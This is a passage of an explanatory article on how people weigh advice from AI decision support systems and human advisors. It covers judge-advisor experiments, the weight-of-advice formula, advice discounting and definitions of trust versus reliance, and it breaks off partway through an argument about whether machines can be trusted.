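# Trust in AI decision support systems and in human advisors

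## What counts as advice from a decision support system

A decision support system is a computer system that gives a recommendation, an estimate or a warning to a person who then makes the final decision. Many of these systems now use artificial intelligence (AI). The user is in much the same position as someone who has just heard a colleague's opinion. If the advice differs from her own opinion, she must decide how much to revise her opinion, usually without knowing how good the advisor is. Many researchers hold that trust determines this decision, for machine advisors as much as for human ones.

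Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) opens with a case of this kind. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, sees patients on her own but is not a doctor. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then a yellow box on her computer displayed advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

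Njeri told the reporter that about half of the system's recommendations help her and that few are wrong. The yellow box doesn't show whether a given recommendation is in the helpful half. This hardly mattered with the infant, because she could check with a stethoscope in moments and needed very little trust to do so. A clinician can't so quickly test advice to drop an antibiotic from a prescription, and has to judge how much weight to give it.

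### Advice, action and embedded AI

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on people who take advice from machines, defines advice as communication about what the decision-maker should do, made in the context of a decision, with "actual or apparent intent" to guide what she does. Because the intent can be merely apparent, a program's output can count as advice whether or not the program intends anything. The definition also leaves open whether the advisor knows more than the person it advises. A prompt to listen to the heart because of the heart rate on a monitor is advice, while the rate alone is information. An estimate also counts as advice when the decision-maker has to produce her own.

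Baines and colleagues separate advisory AI from "performative" AI, which acts without waiting for a human. They also describe an intermediate system that acts by itself until a human overseer overrides it. A practical test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If Njeri had ignored the yellow box, the boy would have gone home with a cold, whereas an automatic emergency brake stops the car even if the driver ignores it.

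Njeri's system, AI Consult, is close to this border but does not cross it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the 2024 version, the clinician pressed a button in the patient's electronic record to get comments from a language model. The 2025 version runs in the background each time the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell is an optional note, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before she can continue. Even the red alert is advice, because after acknowledging it she may carry on as she had planned.

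The change between versions matters for what "using advice" means. Clinicians called on the first version in only about 60% of visits. Researchers who study only how people respond to advice on the screen will miss clinicians who never press the button and so don't use the advisor at all.

AI Consult is also an example of embedded AI. Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley, in their review *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), sort AI by the form in which people meet it: robot, virtual or embedded. A robot has a body, like ElliQ, a tabletop device that suggests activities to older people living alone. Virtual AI has a recognisable identity but no body; the chatbot ChatGPT is the obvious current case. Embedded AI works inside other software and has neither a face nor a character of its own. The user of a medical record, a map or a bank's lending software may not know that it is there. (AI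 Consult has a name, but what the clinician meets is a coloured signal in the record she was already filling in.)

This is a difference in presentation and not necessarily in the underlying model. AI Consult in the Kenyan clinics ran on GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT. The same model can therefore appear to one person as a conversation partner and to another as a yellow bell, and findings about trust in the first do not necessarily apply to the second. Glikson and Woolley treat the AI's form as one of the factors that shape trust, which is a reason to be wary of any finding about "AI" in general.

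### The judge-advisor experiment

Clinics often don't record a clinician's opinion before the advice is given, which makes it hard to measure how much the advice changed it. Psychologists can measure this more cleanly with an experimental setup called the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the decision-maker. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) is an early and much cited paper on this setup.

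1. The decision-maker receives a question with a definite answer that she is unlikely to know exactly, such as the distance between two European capitals.
2. She gives a first answer.
3. She sees the advisor's answer, perhaps with a description of the advisor.
4. She gives a final answer, which may be the old one, the advisor's, or anything else.

The researcher then varies only the label that says where the advice came from. If two groups see the same number, but one believes it came from a person and the other believes it came from a program, any difference in how far they shift their estimates is due to the label. Comparing real doctors with real software could not isolate this effect, because the advice itself would differ.

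*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) used a current version of this design with 69 participants. Each made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice that the researchers controlled, and submitted a final forecast. The screen attributed the advice to a company's AI, the participant's personal AI assistant or a human expert. In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to see the personal assistant's advice, and some never did, much like the clinicians who did not press the button.

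*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the same sequence with 50 US physicians. They watched a video of an actor with chest pain, answered questions about the case, saw a language model's response and could then revise their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the half who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% for the half who saw a Black woman. These gains suggest that the physicians used the advice, though a second look at the case may also explain them. But the rise in scores does not measure how far the physicians moved toward the advice, since a doctor can adopt a bad suggestion as completely as a good one.

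The order of the steps is essential. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with US physicians, compared a workflow in which the doctor answers before consulting the AI with one in which the AI's output comes first. Both occur in practice, but in the second the doctor gives no independent first answer from which to measure a change in the doctor's answer.

### The weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers summarise the movement in one figure, the weight of advice:

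weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In a worked example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, a decision-maker first answers 150, receives advice of 163, and gives a final answer of 155. She has moved 5 of the 13 units between her first answer and the advice, so her final answer is a weighted average with a weight of 5/13, or 0.38, on the advice and 0.62 on her first answer. A weight of 0 on the advice would mean that she ignored it, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it.

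The figure behaves well only when the final answer lies between the two opinions and these are a fair distance apart.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Weight of advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 163 | 155 | 0.38 | Moved part of the way |
| 150 | 163 | 147 | −0.23 | Moved away from the advice |
| 150 | 163 | 170 | 1.54 | Went past the advice |
| 150 | 151 | 153 | 3.00 | Small change, tiny gap |
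| 150 | 150 | 150 | undefined | Advice equalled the first answer |

In the last row, the formula divides by zero because the advice matches the person's initial opinion. An advisor who agrees with someone may make her much more confident, but the weight of advice can't measure this. The fourth row shows that a trivial adjustment can produce a very large weight when the two opinions are nearly the same. Researchers commonly leave such trials out, or set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Setting negative values to 0 treats a person who moved away from the advice the same as one who ignored it.

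Averages can also hide differences in how people treat advice. Himmelstein and Budescu point out that the weights people give advice tend to cluster at 0, at 1, and somewhere in between. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopted it outright and seven who dismissed it. This matters for the well-known finding that people give advice less weight than it deserves, since a low average may result largely from people who dismissed the advice entirely.

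A harder problem is what the weight has to do with trust. Liu and Sinchaisri model a decision-maker who treats her own opinion and the advice as two imperfect measurements of the same quantity, with independent errors, and who leans more on whichever she thinks more precise. In their model

weight of advice = V(own) / (V(own) + V(advisor))

where V is the variance, the average squared size, of the errors that she expects from each source. If she thinks the advisor exactly as accurate as herself, the weight is 0.5. The 0.38 of the worked example corresponds to a belief that the advisor's error variance is 1.6 times her own, say 8 against 5. Now suppose that she loses confidence in herself and her own variance doubles to 10, while her view of the advisor stays where it was. The weight rises to 10/18, or 0.56. An observer might conclude that she had come to trust the advisor more, when she had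 only come to trust herself less. From the weight alone nobody can tell the two apart, so a study of trust needs some separate measure of it.

In many decisions, such as whether an eardrum is perforated, people cannot move partway toward an advisor's answer, so researchers count how often they switch to it after disagreeing. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 images, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI system's diagnosis beside the image. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They ended with the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these (79.2%), kept their own in 90, and chose a third diagnosis in 14.

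The advice may not have caused all of that switching. In the same data, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis 33 times even though the AI had agreed with it. Its advice cannot explain these changes, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation between readings. Only a comparison group that answers twice without advice would show how often people change their minds on their own.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The partly followed cases are the closest that clinical records come to the weights between 0 and 1 that experiments calculate, but identifying them depends on a reviewer's judgement.

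### Three readings of the claim

Researchers were comparing human and statistical judgement long before current AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well. This raised the practical question of what would make people listen to a formula if it is the better advisor.

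Trust is roughly a willingness to depend on an advisor whose errors could harm you. In *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, Kares and colleagues (2023) call trust in both humans and automated systems essential to everyday work. Glikson and Woolley write that the success of AI in organisations "critically depends on workers' trust". Most people would probably go on to agree that trust matters as much for decision support systems as for human advisors, but "as much" can mean at least three things.

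It may mean that trust changes the use of advice by the same amount whether the advice comes from a person or a program. The judge-advisor experiment can test this claim about effect size. Suppose that greater trust raises the weight of a colleague's advice from 0.3 to 0.5, and the weight of a program's advice from 0.3 to 0.35. Trust would then matter for both, but less for the program. Baines and colleagues conclude that trust increases the use of advice from humans and from AI, and add that it may develop from different qualities in the two. This establishes that the effect has the same direction for both, but not whether it is the same size.

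Another reading is that misplaced trust does as much harm with a machine as with a person. That harm depends not only on the weight of advice but also on how often the advisor is wrong, how serious the errors are and how many people receive the same advice. In the Kenyan trial, 52 clinical officers worked with one model. A blind spot in that model could affect the patients of all 52, whereas a senior colleague with the same blind spot misleads only those who ask. The harm could therefore be very different even if people responded to trust identically in both cases.

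The remaining interpretation is philosophical and holds that a machine is as fit an object of trust as a person. Kares and colleagues adopt a standard definition of trust, in which one party accepts vulnerability to the actions of another, expecting it to do something that matters. Weight of advice cannot show whether a program can be a "party" in that sense or only something people rely on, as they rely on a bridge. For example, two forecasters may both move their estimates from 150 to 155, one because she has faith in her advisor and the other because she has looked up its error rate.

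## The conflict between one's own opinion and an advisor's

When a decision-maker and an advisor give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) gives the example of a student who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then sees that an advisor has dated it to 1830. The answers are 75 years apart, so at least one of them must be off by 37 years or more. The student can work this out from the two dates alone, but can't tell from them which answer is that far off.

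The canal opened in 1869, so the student's answer was 36 years too late and K's was 39 years too early. The midpoint between their answers is mid-1867, which is almost right, but only because the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth. If the canal had opened in 1905, moving to the midpoint would have replaced the student's correct answer with a wrong one. The disagreement gives the student a reason to doubt the first answer but doesn't show how far to move toward K's.

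### How much weight the advice deserves

Under some simplifying assumptions, there is an exact answer to the question of how far to move. Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, so that neither party tends to answer too high or too low, and that the errors are independent, so that one party's error gives no clue to the other's. A final answer that puts weight w on the advice then has the error

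(1 − w) × own error + w × advisor's error

and the variance of that error is

(1 − w)² × V(own) + w² × V(advisor).

Raising w shrinks the part that comes from the decision-maker's own error and enlarges the part that comes from the advisor's. The total is smallest where a small change in w alters both parts by the same amount, which happens when (1 − w) × V(own) = w × V(advisor). Solving for w gives

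best weight = V(own) / (V(own) + V(advisor)).

This is the expression from Liu and Sinchaisri's model, with her and the advisor's actual errors in place of the ones she expects.

In this example, a decision-maker's errors have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10. The table gives the typical error of her final answer, measured as the standard deviation, for three advisors of different quality.

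| Weight on the advice | Advisor's typical error is 5 | Advisor's typical error is 10 | Advisor's typical error is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 16.1 |
| 1 (adopts it) | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Best weight | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With the good advisor the variances are 100 and 25, so the best weight on the advice is 100/125, or 0.8. The advisor is twice as accurate as she is, but the advice should get four times the weight of her own opinion because the formula uses squared errors. Her opinion still helps, since the error is 4.5 with the best weights and 5.0 with the advice alone. An even split gives 5.6, which is worse than adopting the advice. Splitting evenly is worse than using the more accurate opinion alone whenever one party's error variance is more than three times the other's. The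 poor advisor in the last column also deserves some weight, though an even split with this advisor would be worse than asking nobody.

Real advisors often share errors with the people they advise. Two doctors who learned from the same textbook will repeat its mistakes together. If the errors have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

best weight = (V(own) − C) / (V(own) + V(advisor) − 2C)

where C is r times the two typical errors multiplied together. For two equally good parties the best weight stays at 0.5, but there is less to gain. With typical errors of 10 each, the even split brings the error down to 7.1 if the errors are independent, to 8.7 if r is 0.5, and not at all if r is 1.

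When a decision-maker and an advisor differ in accuracy, positively correlated errors raise the best weight on the more accurate estimate. If the decision-maker's typical error is 10 and the advisor's is 5, the best weight on the advice is 0.8 when their errors are independent and 1 when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the decision-maker's estimate amounts to the advisor's estimate with noise added, so mixing it in improves nothing. At higher correlations the best weight exceeds 1, so she should move past the advice, further from her own estimate, which looks odd in experimental data. If both parties are biased in the same direction by the same amount, no weight removes that bias.

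### How far people actually move

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to a low, medium or high level on a judgement task, then stopped telling them how well they were doing and offered them advice. The participants moved their estimates about 20 to 30% of the way toward the advisor's, according to Yaniv's account. They moved further when the advisor had more experience than they did.

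Even experienced participants took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer attribute this to a reluctance to reject help completely, but it also fits the formula, which gives a weight of 0.2 to an advisor whose typical error is twice one's own. The formula doesn't easily explain why experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, since importance doesn't change anyone's accuracy. Harvey and Fischer think these participants wanted to share the responsibility, which would mean that people take advice partly for reasons other than accuracy.

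Advice discounting means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, so a low weight alone doesn't establish it. Yaniv tested for it by comparing the weight people gave advice with the weight that would have been best. Thirty students dated 15 historical events, and for each event a computer then showed them an estimate picked at random from 50 earlier answers by other students. The advisors were therefore about as accurate as the students they advised, with an average error of 50 years compared with 56. Students earned a bonus for each final answer with a smaller than average error. The mean weight they gave advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. The best weights, calculated for each question from the true dates, averaged 0.44.

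Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, use the term egocentric discounting for people's tendency to give an advisor's opinion less weight than their own. Participants in their experiments could tell good advice from poor and gave the good advice more weight, but they discounted both. Across more than a hundred samples, the average weight given to advice is higher than in these early experiments, at about 0.4, and rises to about 0.5 when participants believe the advice is of high quality.

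### Declining, adopting and compromising

The individual weights behind Yaniv's average of 0.27 varied widely. Of these, 58% were 0.3 or lower, 22% were 0.7 or higher, and only a fifth were near an even split. Himmelstein and Budescu model such responses in two stages. The decision-maker first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, which they regard as a quick and easy choice. She goes on to judge how far to move, which takes more effort, only if she has chosen to compromise.

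Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the experiments differed a great deal, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised. Cultural differences in advice taking may also come from how often people choose each response. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* reports that Chinese participants took more advice than German ones, mainly because they more often averaged their own opinion with the advisor's. Both groups used advice less than they should have.

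The mix of responses affects accuracy even when the average weight on advice stays the same. The good advisor in the table has a typical error of 5, and the decision-maker has one of 10. If she always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, her typical error falls to 7.2. If she adopts the advice in three cases out of ten and ignores it in the rest, the average weight is the same but her typical error is 8.8. At the same rate of adoption, she can do better than 8.8 only if she can tell which cases to adopt the advice in.

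### When the advice is far from one's own opinion

Yaniv also varied the distance between the advice and the student's first answer, and split the students into a better-informed and a less informed half. The better-informed half gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice a weight of 0.17. The less informed half gave near advice 0.44 and far advice 0.49, with no clear trend.

Distance affects the best weight only because the two parties' error variances are unknown, and a large gap is evidence about them. Two people with typical errors of 10 and 5 will usually disagree by around 11. If they disagree by 40, one of them is probably a worse judge than either had supposed. A well-informed person then has some reason to suspect the advisor, but a person who was guessing does not, which would explain the difference between Yaniv's two groups. That difference was less clear in a further experiment,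 in which a computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to the student's answer or subtracting it. Both groups then gave less weight to distant advice.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, suspected that three categories of distance were too coarse to show the shape of the effect. They asked 27 students to estimate the distances between European capitals, then generated advice that differed from each first answer by 5 to 75%. As this difference grew, the weight the students gave the advice rose steeply and then slowly declined, so they gave little weight to both very near and far advice. When the advice was nearest, they kept their first answer about 80% of the time and became more confident in it. This gain in confidence had disappeared by the time the advice was 35 to 40%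 away. A weight of 0 can therefore mean either that the decision-maker dismissed the advice or that she took it as confirmation.

In the same experiment, people changed their answers by more kilometres when the advice was further from their own answer, but by a smaller fraction of the gap. Researchers disagree about whether that fraction always falls with distance. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, found that people gave more weight to more distant advice in a task where they could decide how many opinions to look at.

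In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky showed people two, four or eight opinions and found that they tended to disregard the ones furthest from their own. Dropping opinions far from the middle of the group is a good strategy, but
using one's own answer as the reference point can go badly wrong, because a person who is herself the outlier will discard the opinions that would have corrected her.

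### Explanations of discounting

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. The student who said 1905 may remember something about European trade in that period, but sees no reasons for K's estimate of 1830. If people weigh opinions by the evidence they can recall, they will usually favor their own. This also explains why better-informed students discounted advice more, since they could recall more evidence for their own estimates.

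A simpler possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and adjust too little, as they do with any number they have just considered. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a 2022 article on doctors' use of algorithms, lists anchoring among the proposed mechanisms.

One kind of experiment counts against both explanations. Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, secretly swapped the labels, so that participants saw their own estimate presented as the advisor's and the advisor's presented as their own. They favoured whichever number they believed to be theirs. If the first answer acted as an anchor, it should have kept its pull under the wrong label. And a new label shouldn't change what someone knows in favour of 1905 or 1830. (A defender of Yaniv could reply that people find reasons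 for any answer that they take to be their own. That would save the explanation but turn the reasons into a result of the preference.)

People may discount advice because they think they are better judges than their advisors. Harvey and Fischer suggested this, and Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Context of advice* reviews a good deal of support for it. People who estimate someone's weight from a blurred photograph are less confident in their answers than people who see a clear one, and they discount advice less. People discount advice more when researchers have made them feel powerful. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because in one experiment Jaquiery cites, people gave advice less weight than their own ratings of themselves and the advisor justified.

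That experiment is from Jack Soll and Albert Mannes's *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011). The paper also reports that people often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates but took the average when they combined other people's estimates, although both groups received the same feedback about accuracy. The difficulty seems to come from having one's own opinion, not from combining numbers.

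Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, compared people who could form their own opinion with people who could not. One group estimated the calories in a named food, saw five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. The other group saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter. The group that knew the food missed by 76 calories on average, while the other group missed by 66 and was less confident. In a second experiment, people who saw the food's name but never had to give a first answer did no better, so knowing the name was enough to reduce accuracy. The simple average of all six estimates missed by about 55 calories.

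Jaquiery concludes that no single explanation has survived testing. Several may operate together. The swapped labels suggest that any successful explanation must account for why people favour an answer merely because they think it is theirs.

### Whether discounting is a mistake

Trouche and colleagues defend discounting advice as a precaution. Other people's interests may lead them to deceive us, a risk that doesn't arise with our own eyes and memory. Someone who moved halfway toward every opinion would be easy to exploit. Jaquiery gives the example of an employee who asks a colleague whether to apply for a promotion that the colleague also wants. Even a well-meaning advisor may have thought about the question for only a minute when the decision-maker has thought about it for a week, and either may misunderstand the other.

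None of these dangers was present in Yaniv's experiment, where the advisors were students who had answered the same questions earlier and had nothing to gain. Jaquiery accepts this, and argues in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the thesis, that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but that they bring habits from a world in which too much trust can be very harmful. Discounting advice is therefore understandable, but that doesn't make it correct when the decision-maker has good reason to think the advisor is honest and competent.

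A decision-maker can also have reason to give advice little weight without suspecting the advisor. The variance of the final error rises equally on either side of the best weight, so any weight above 0 and below twice the best one is better than ignoring the advice. In the table, 0.3 is the only weight above 0 that improves on the decision-maker's own answer with all three advisors. It helps until the advisor's typical error is about 2.4 times hers, while an even split stops helping at 1.7 times and a weight of 0.8 at 1.2 times. Someone who doesn't know how good her advisor is might therefore reasonably choose 0.3.

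When the advisor and the decision-maker are about equally accurate, giving the advice too little weight reduces accuracy only slightly. Yaniv's students cut their average error from 56 to 45 years despite their low weights, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only a few per cent more. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) studied what happens when a decision-maker weights the two estimates by a mistaken idea of their accuracy. A decision-maker whose typical error is 1.5 times the advisor's can misjudge the ratio of their error variances by 50% in either direction and still do better than by weighting the two estimates equally.

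Giving advice too little weight adds a lot of error when the advisor is much better. With the advisor whose typical error is 5, a weight of 0.3 leaves an error 60% larger than the best weight does. People don't adjust their weights enough to avoid this. In an experiment with 46 participants and seven kinds of advisor, *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) found that the weight stayed below 0.5 even when the advisor was more accurate than the participant. Discounting advice is therefore reasonable when the advisor is unknown, but hard to justify when the advisor has a record of being right more often. The same applies to a decision support system that outperforms its users, if they can tell that it does.

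### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have concentrated on disagreements between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. They ask what each peer should believe after discovering the disagreement.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Christensen thinks that each should now be much less confident and regard the two answers as about equally likely. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends the same view by considering what would follow if I were entitled to favour my own answer whenever a peer and I disagree. After a hundred disagreements, I could count how often I had judged myself to be right and conclude that I was the better judge,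 without having checked a single answer. Since nobody can learn that merely from disagreeing, Elga infers that I was not entitled to favour my answer.

The standard objection to this view is that it undermines itself. Some philosophers whom its defenders consider peers reject it, so by their own rule the defenders should be much less confident in it.

Thomas Kelly takes the opposite side in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argues that what a person ought to believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the bill really comes to $43 each and I added it up correctly, the figures on the bill support $43 as strongly after my friend's mistake as before. I may therefore keep my answer, and my friend should give up $45, even though we are equally good at arithmetic in general.

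The friend who made the mistake feels just as sure as the one who didn't. If both are told to keep the answer that the evidence supports, both will keep their own, including the one who should change. Kelly can reply that a rule may be right even if people misapply it, but the rule is little help to someone deciding what to do about a disagreement.

Splitting the difference in this debate usually means dividing one's confidence between the two answers rather than averaging them. Neither friend should conclude that the share is $44, because both calculations rule it out. Averaging works for estimates that scatter around the truth, such as dates or distances. A clinician who thinks that a child has a cold can't average that diagnosis with advice that points to a heart defect, but she can take both possibilities seriously and listen to the heart.

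For estimates by peers with independent errors, the formula gives a weight of 0.5, which agrees with Elga and Christensen. But peers have the same evidence by definition, so they are likely to share errors too, and moving halfway will improve their estimates less than the formula implies. Yaniv's results also give Kelly's view some support. When the computer generated the advice, half of it pointed toward the true date and half away from it. The students weren't told which was which, but they gave the helpful advice somewhat more weight. The better-informed students gave far advice a weight of 0.27 when it was helpful and 0.18 when it wasn't. Their own knowledge helped them a little in judging who was right, so setting it aside completely would have discarded useful information.

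### The advisor's unknown error

The formula requires the advisor's error variance, which the decision-maker rarely knows. Yaniv's students knew their advisors only by a letter. A decision-maker who could compare past advice with the correct answers could estimate the variance, but ten comparisons would still leave an uncertainty of about 45% in the estimate.

A person who never learns the correct answers can observe only how far her opinions differ from the advisor's. If their errors are independent and unbiased, the average squared difference equals the sum of their error variances, V(own) + V(advisor). If her typical error is 10 and the advisor's is 5, this sum is 100 + 25 = 125. She can observe the total but not how much of it comes from each of them. If she is slightly overconfident and puts her own typical error at 8, she will attribute 64 to herself and the remaining 61 to the advisor.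 She will then conclude that they are about equally accurate and give the advice a weight of 0.51, when the best weight is 0.8.

When a clinician and an advisor disagree, she needs to see outcomes to learn how many of the errors are hers and how many are the advisor's, but outcomes often come late or never. If she follows advice to drop an antibiotic, for example, she may not hear from the patient again. She still has to decide how much weight to give the next recommendation, and because she doesn't know the advisor's error rate, she relies on her trust in the advisor.

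## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People who follow an advisor without knowing its error rate usually say that they trust it. They also say this of a friend, a bank, a climbing rope and a weather forecast, and they may not mean the same thing each time. Two definitions of trust are especially common in research on decision support systems, one written for trust in people and the other for trust in machines.

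### Two definitions

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, and doesn't depend on whether that person can monitor or control the other party. A manager trusts a subordinate in this sense if she lets him handle an important client and would do so even if she couldn't listen in.

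Trust in this sense is a state of mind that comes before any action. Mayer and Davis later pointed out that the definition separates trust from its outcomes, the risks a person then takes. Something must also be at stake, since a person who loses nothing if the advice is wrong has no need to trust the advisor. The definition does not include whether the other party deserves the trust or the reasons for trusting, which Mayer and colleagues treat separately as the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

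John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine, and its motives are not part of the definition. But this attitude is close to a belief, and it doesn't require the willingness to be vulnerable that Mayer and colleagues include. A patient might think that a surgeon would probably cure her but refuse the operation because she can't face the risk. Lee and See's definition seems to count her as trusting the surgeon, while Mayer and colleagues' does not.

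Many researchers use neither Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust nor Lee and See's. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 questionnaire studies. Thirteen started from Mayer and colleagues' definition, two started from Lee and See's framework, and thirteen stated no clear definition. One study defined trust as the belief and intention to adopt an algorithm continuously. Researchers who use that definition cannot test whether trust leads people to use a system, because the definition already includes the intention to use it.

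Under both standard definitions, trust is an attitude that matters only when something could go wrong. This shared idea is enough for studying advice, where trust means a willingness to depend on an advisor whose errors could do harm.

### Four notions that the word covers

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four notions that people often confuse. The table applies them to a yellow alert that advises a clinician to drop an antibiotic.

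| Notion | What it is | In the clinic | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual trustworthiness | The qualities that make an advisor worth trusting | How often such alerts are right | Compare past alerts with outcomes |
| Perceived trustworthiness | The qualities that people think it has | Her impression that few alerts are wrong | Ask whether the system is reliable |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on it | She is prepared to drop the drug on its advice | Ask whether she would depend on it |
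| Reliance | Acting on its advice | She drops the drug | Compare her decisions with and without the advice |

In the usual model, an accurate system makes a good impression, the impression produces trust, and trust leads to reliance. Everett and colleagues stress that any of these steps can fail. Engineers can make a system safe and accurate, but they can't program the impression users form of it. Users may also report that they trust a system and still not use it, for example because new technology makes them anxious or because the risk seems too high.

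Three of the four notions appear in the formula for the weight of advice. The advisor's true error variance is one part of its actual trustworthiness, the variance that the decision-maker expects is part of its perceived trustworthiness, and the weight measures reliance. The formula has no separate term for trust, because in the model a decision-maker's expectations directly determine what she does. Such a term is needed only if people with the same opinion of an advisor differ in how willing they are to depend on it. Everett and colleagues think that they do, since ratings of an AI's ability don't match ratings of trust perfectly and some people are more trusting in general. They also concede that trust and perceived trustworthiness are hard to separate in practice.

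Everett and colleagues call the last of the four "trusting behaviour" and define it as behaviour that reflects a trusting attitude. This term assumes that people follow advice because they trust its source. "Reliance" is safer because it leaves the cause open. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses the word this way and notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

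### Three hard cases

Suppose an insurance company requires claims handlers to justify in writing any departure from a system's recommendation. One handler thinks the system is poor but follows it to avoid trouble, so she relies on it without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable based on the expectation that the other party will perform. The handler may be willing to be vulnerable to the system's errors, since she could resign, but her willingness comes from what she expects her employer to do. In the company's records, her decisions would look the same as those of a colleague who trusts the system completely.

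People can also do what an advisor recommends without relying on it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, some participants advised by a robot said they distrusted it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." When they complied, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. If they would have made the same choice without the robot, they agreed with it but did not rely on it. Judge-advisor experiments therefore ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so that researchers can tell whether the advice changed it.

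A clinician can trust a system and still check its advice under Mayer and colleagues' definition, because her willingness to be vulnerable must hold whether or not she can monitor the system. Whether she trusts it depends on what she would do if she couldn't check. If she would still follow the advice, her check is a routine, like a pilot's checklist before flying a plane he has no doubts about. If she would refuse, she depends on the check and not on the system. These cases are hard to tell apart in clinics because a careful clinician checks in both.

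The last case is someone who sets an alarm clock before an exam. She depends on the clock and could suffer if it fails. By Lee and See's definition she trusts it, provided that a clock counts as an agent. Mayer and colleagues' definition fits less well, since a clock isn't obviously a "party" and ringing isn't obviously an action. Many philosophers would say that she only relies on the clock. If it fails, she will be annoyed, but if a friend had promised to wake her and forgot, she could feel let down. The main argument against trust in AI starts from this difference.

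### Can people trust a machine?

The argument runs as follows.

1. Trusting someone involves more than relying on them. The person who trusts also expects the other to act from good will towards her, or to honour a commitment.
2. Only something with motives can act from good will, and only something that can recognise an obligation can honour a commitment.
3. AI systems have no such motives and recognise no obligations.
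4. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but can't properly trust them.

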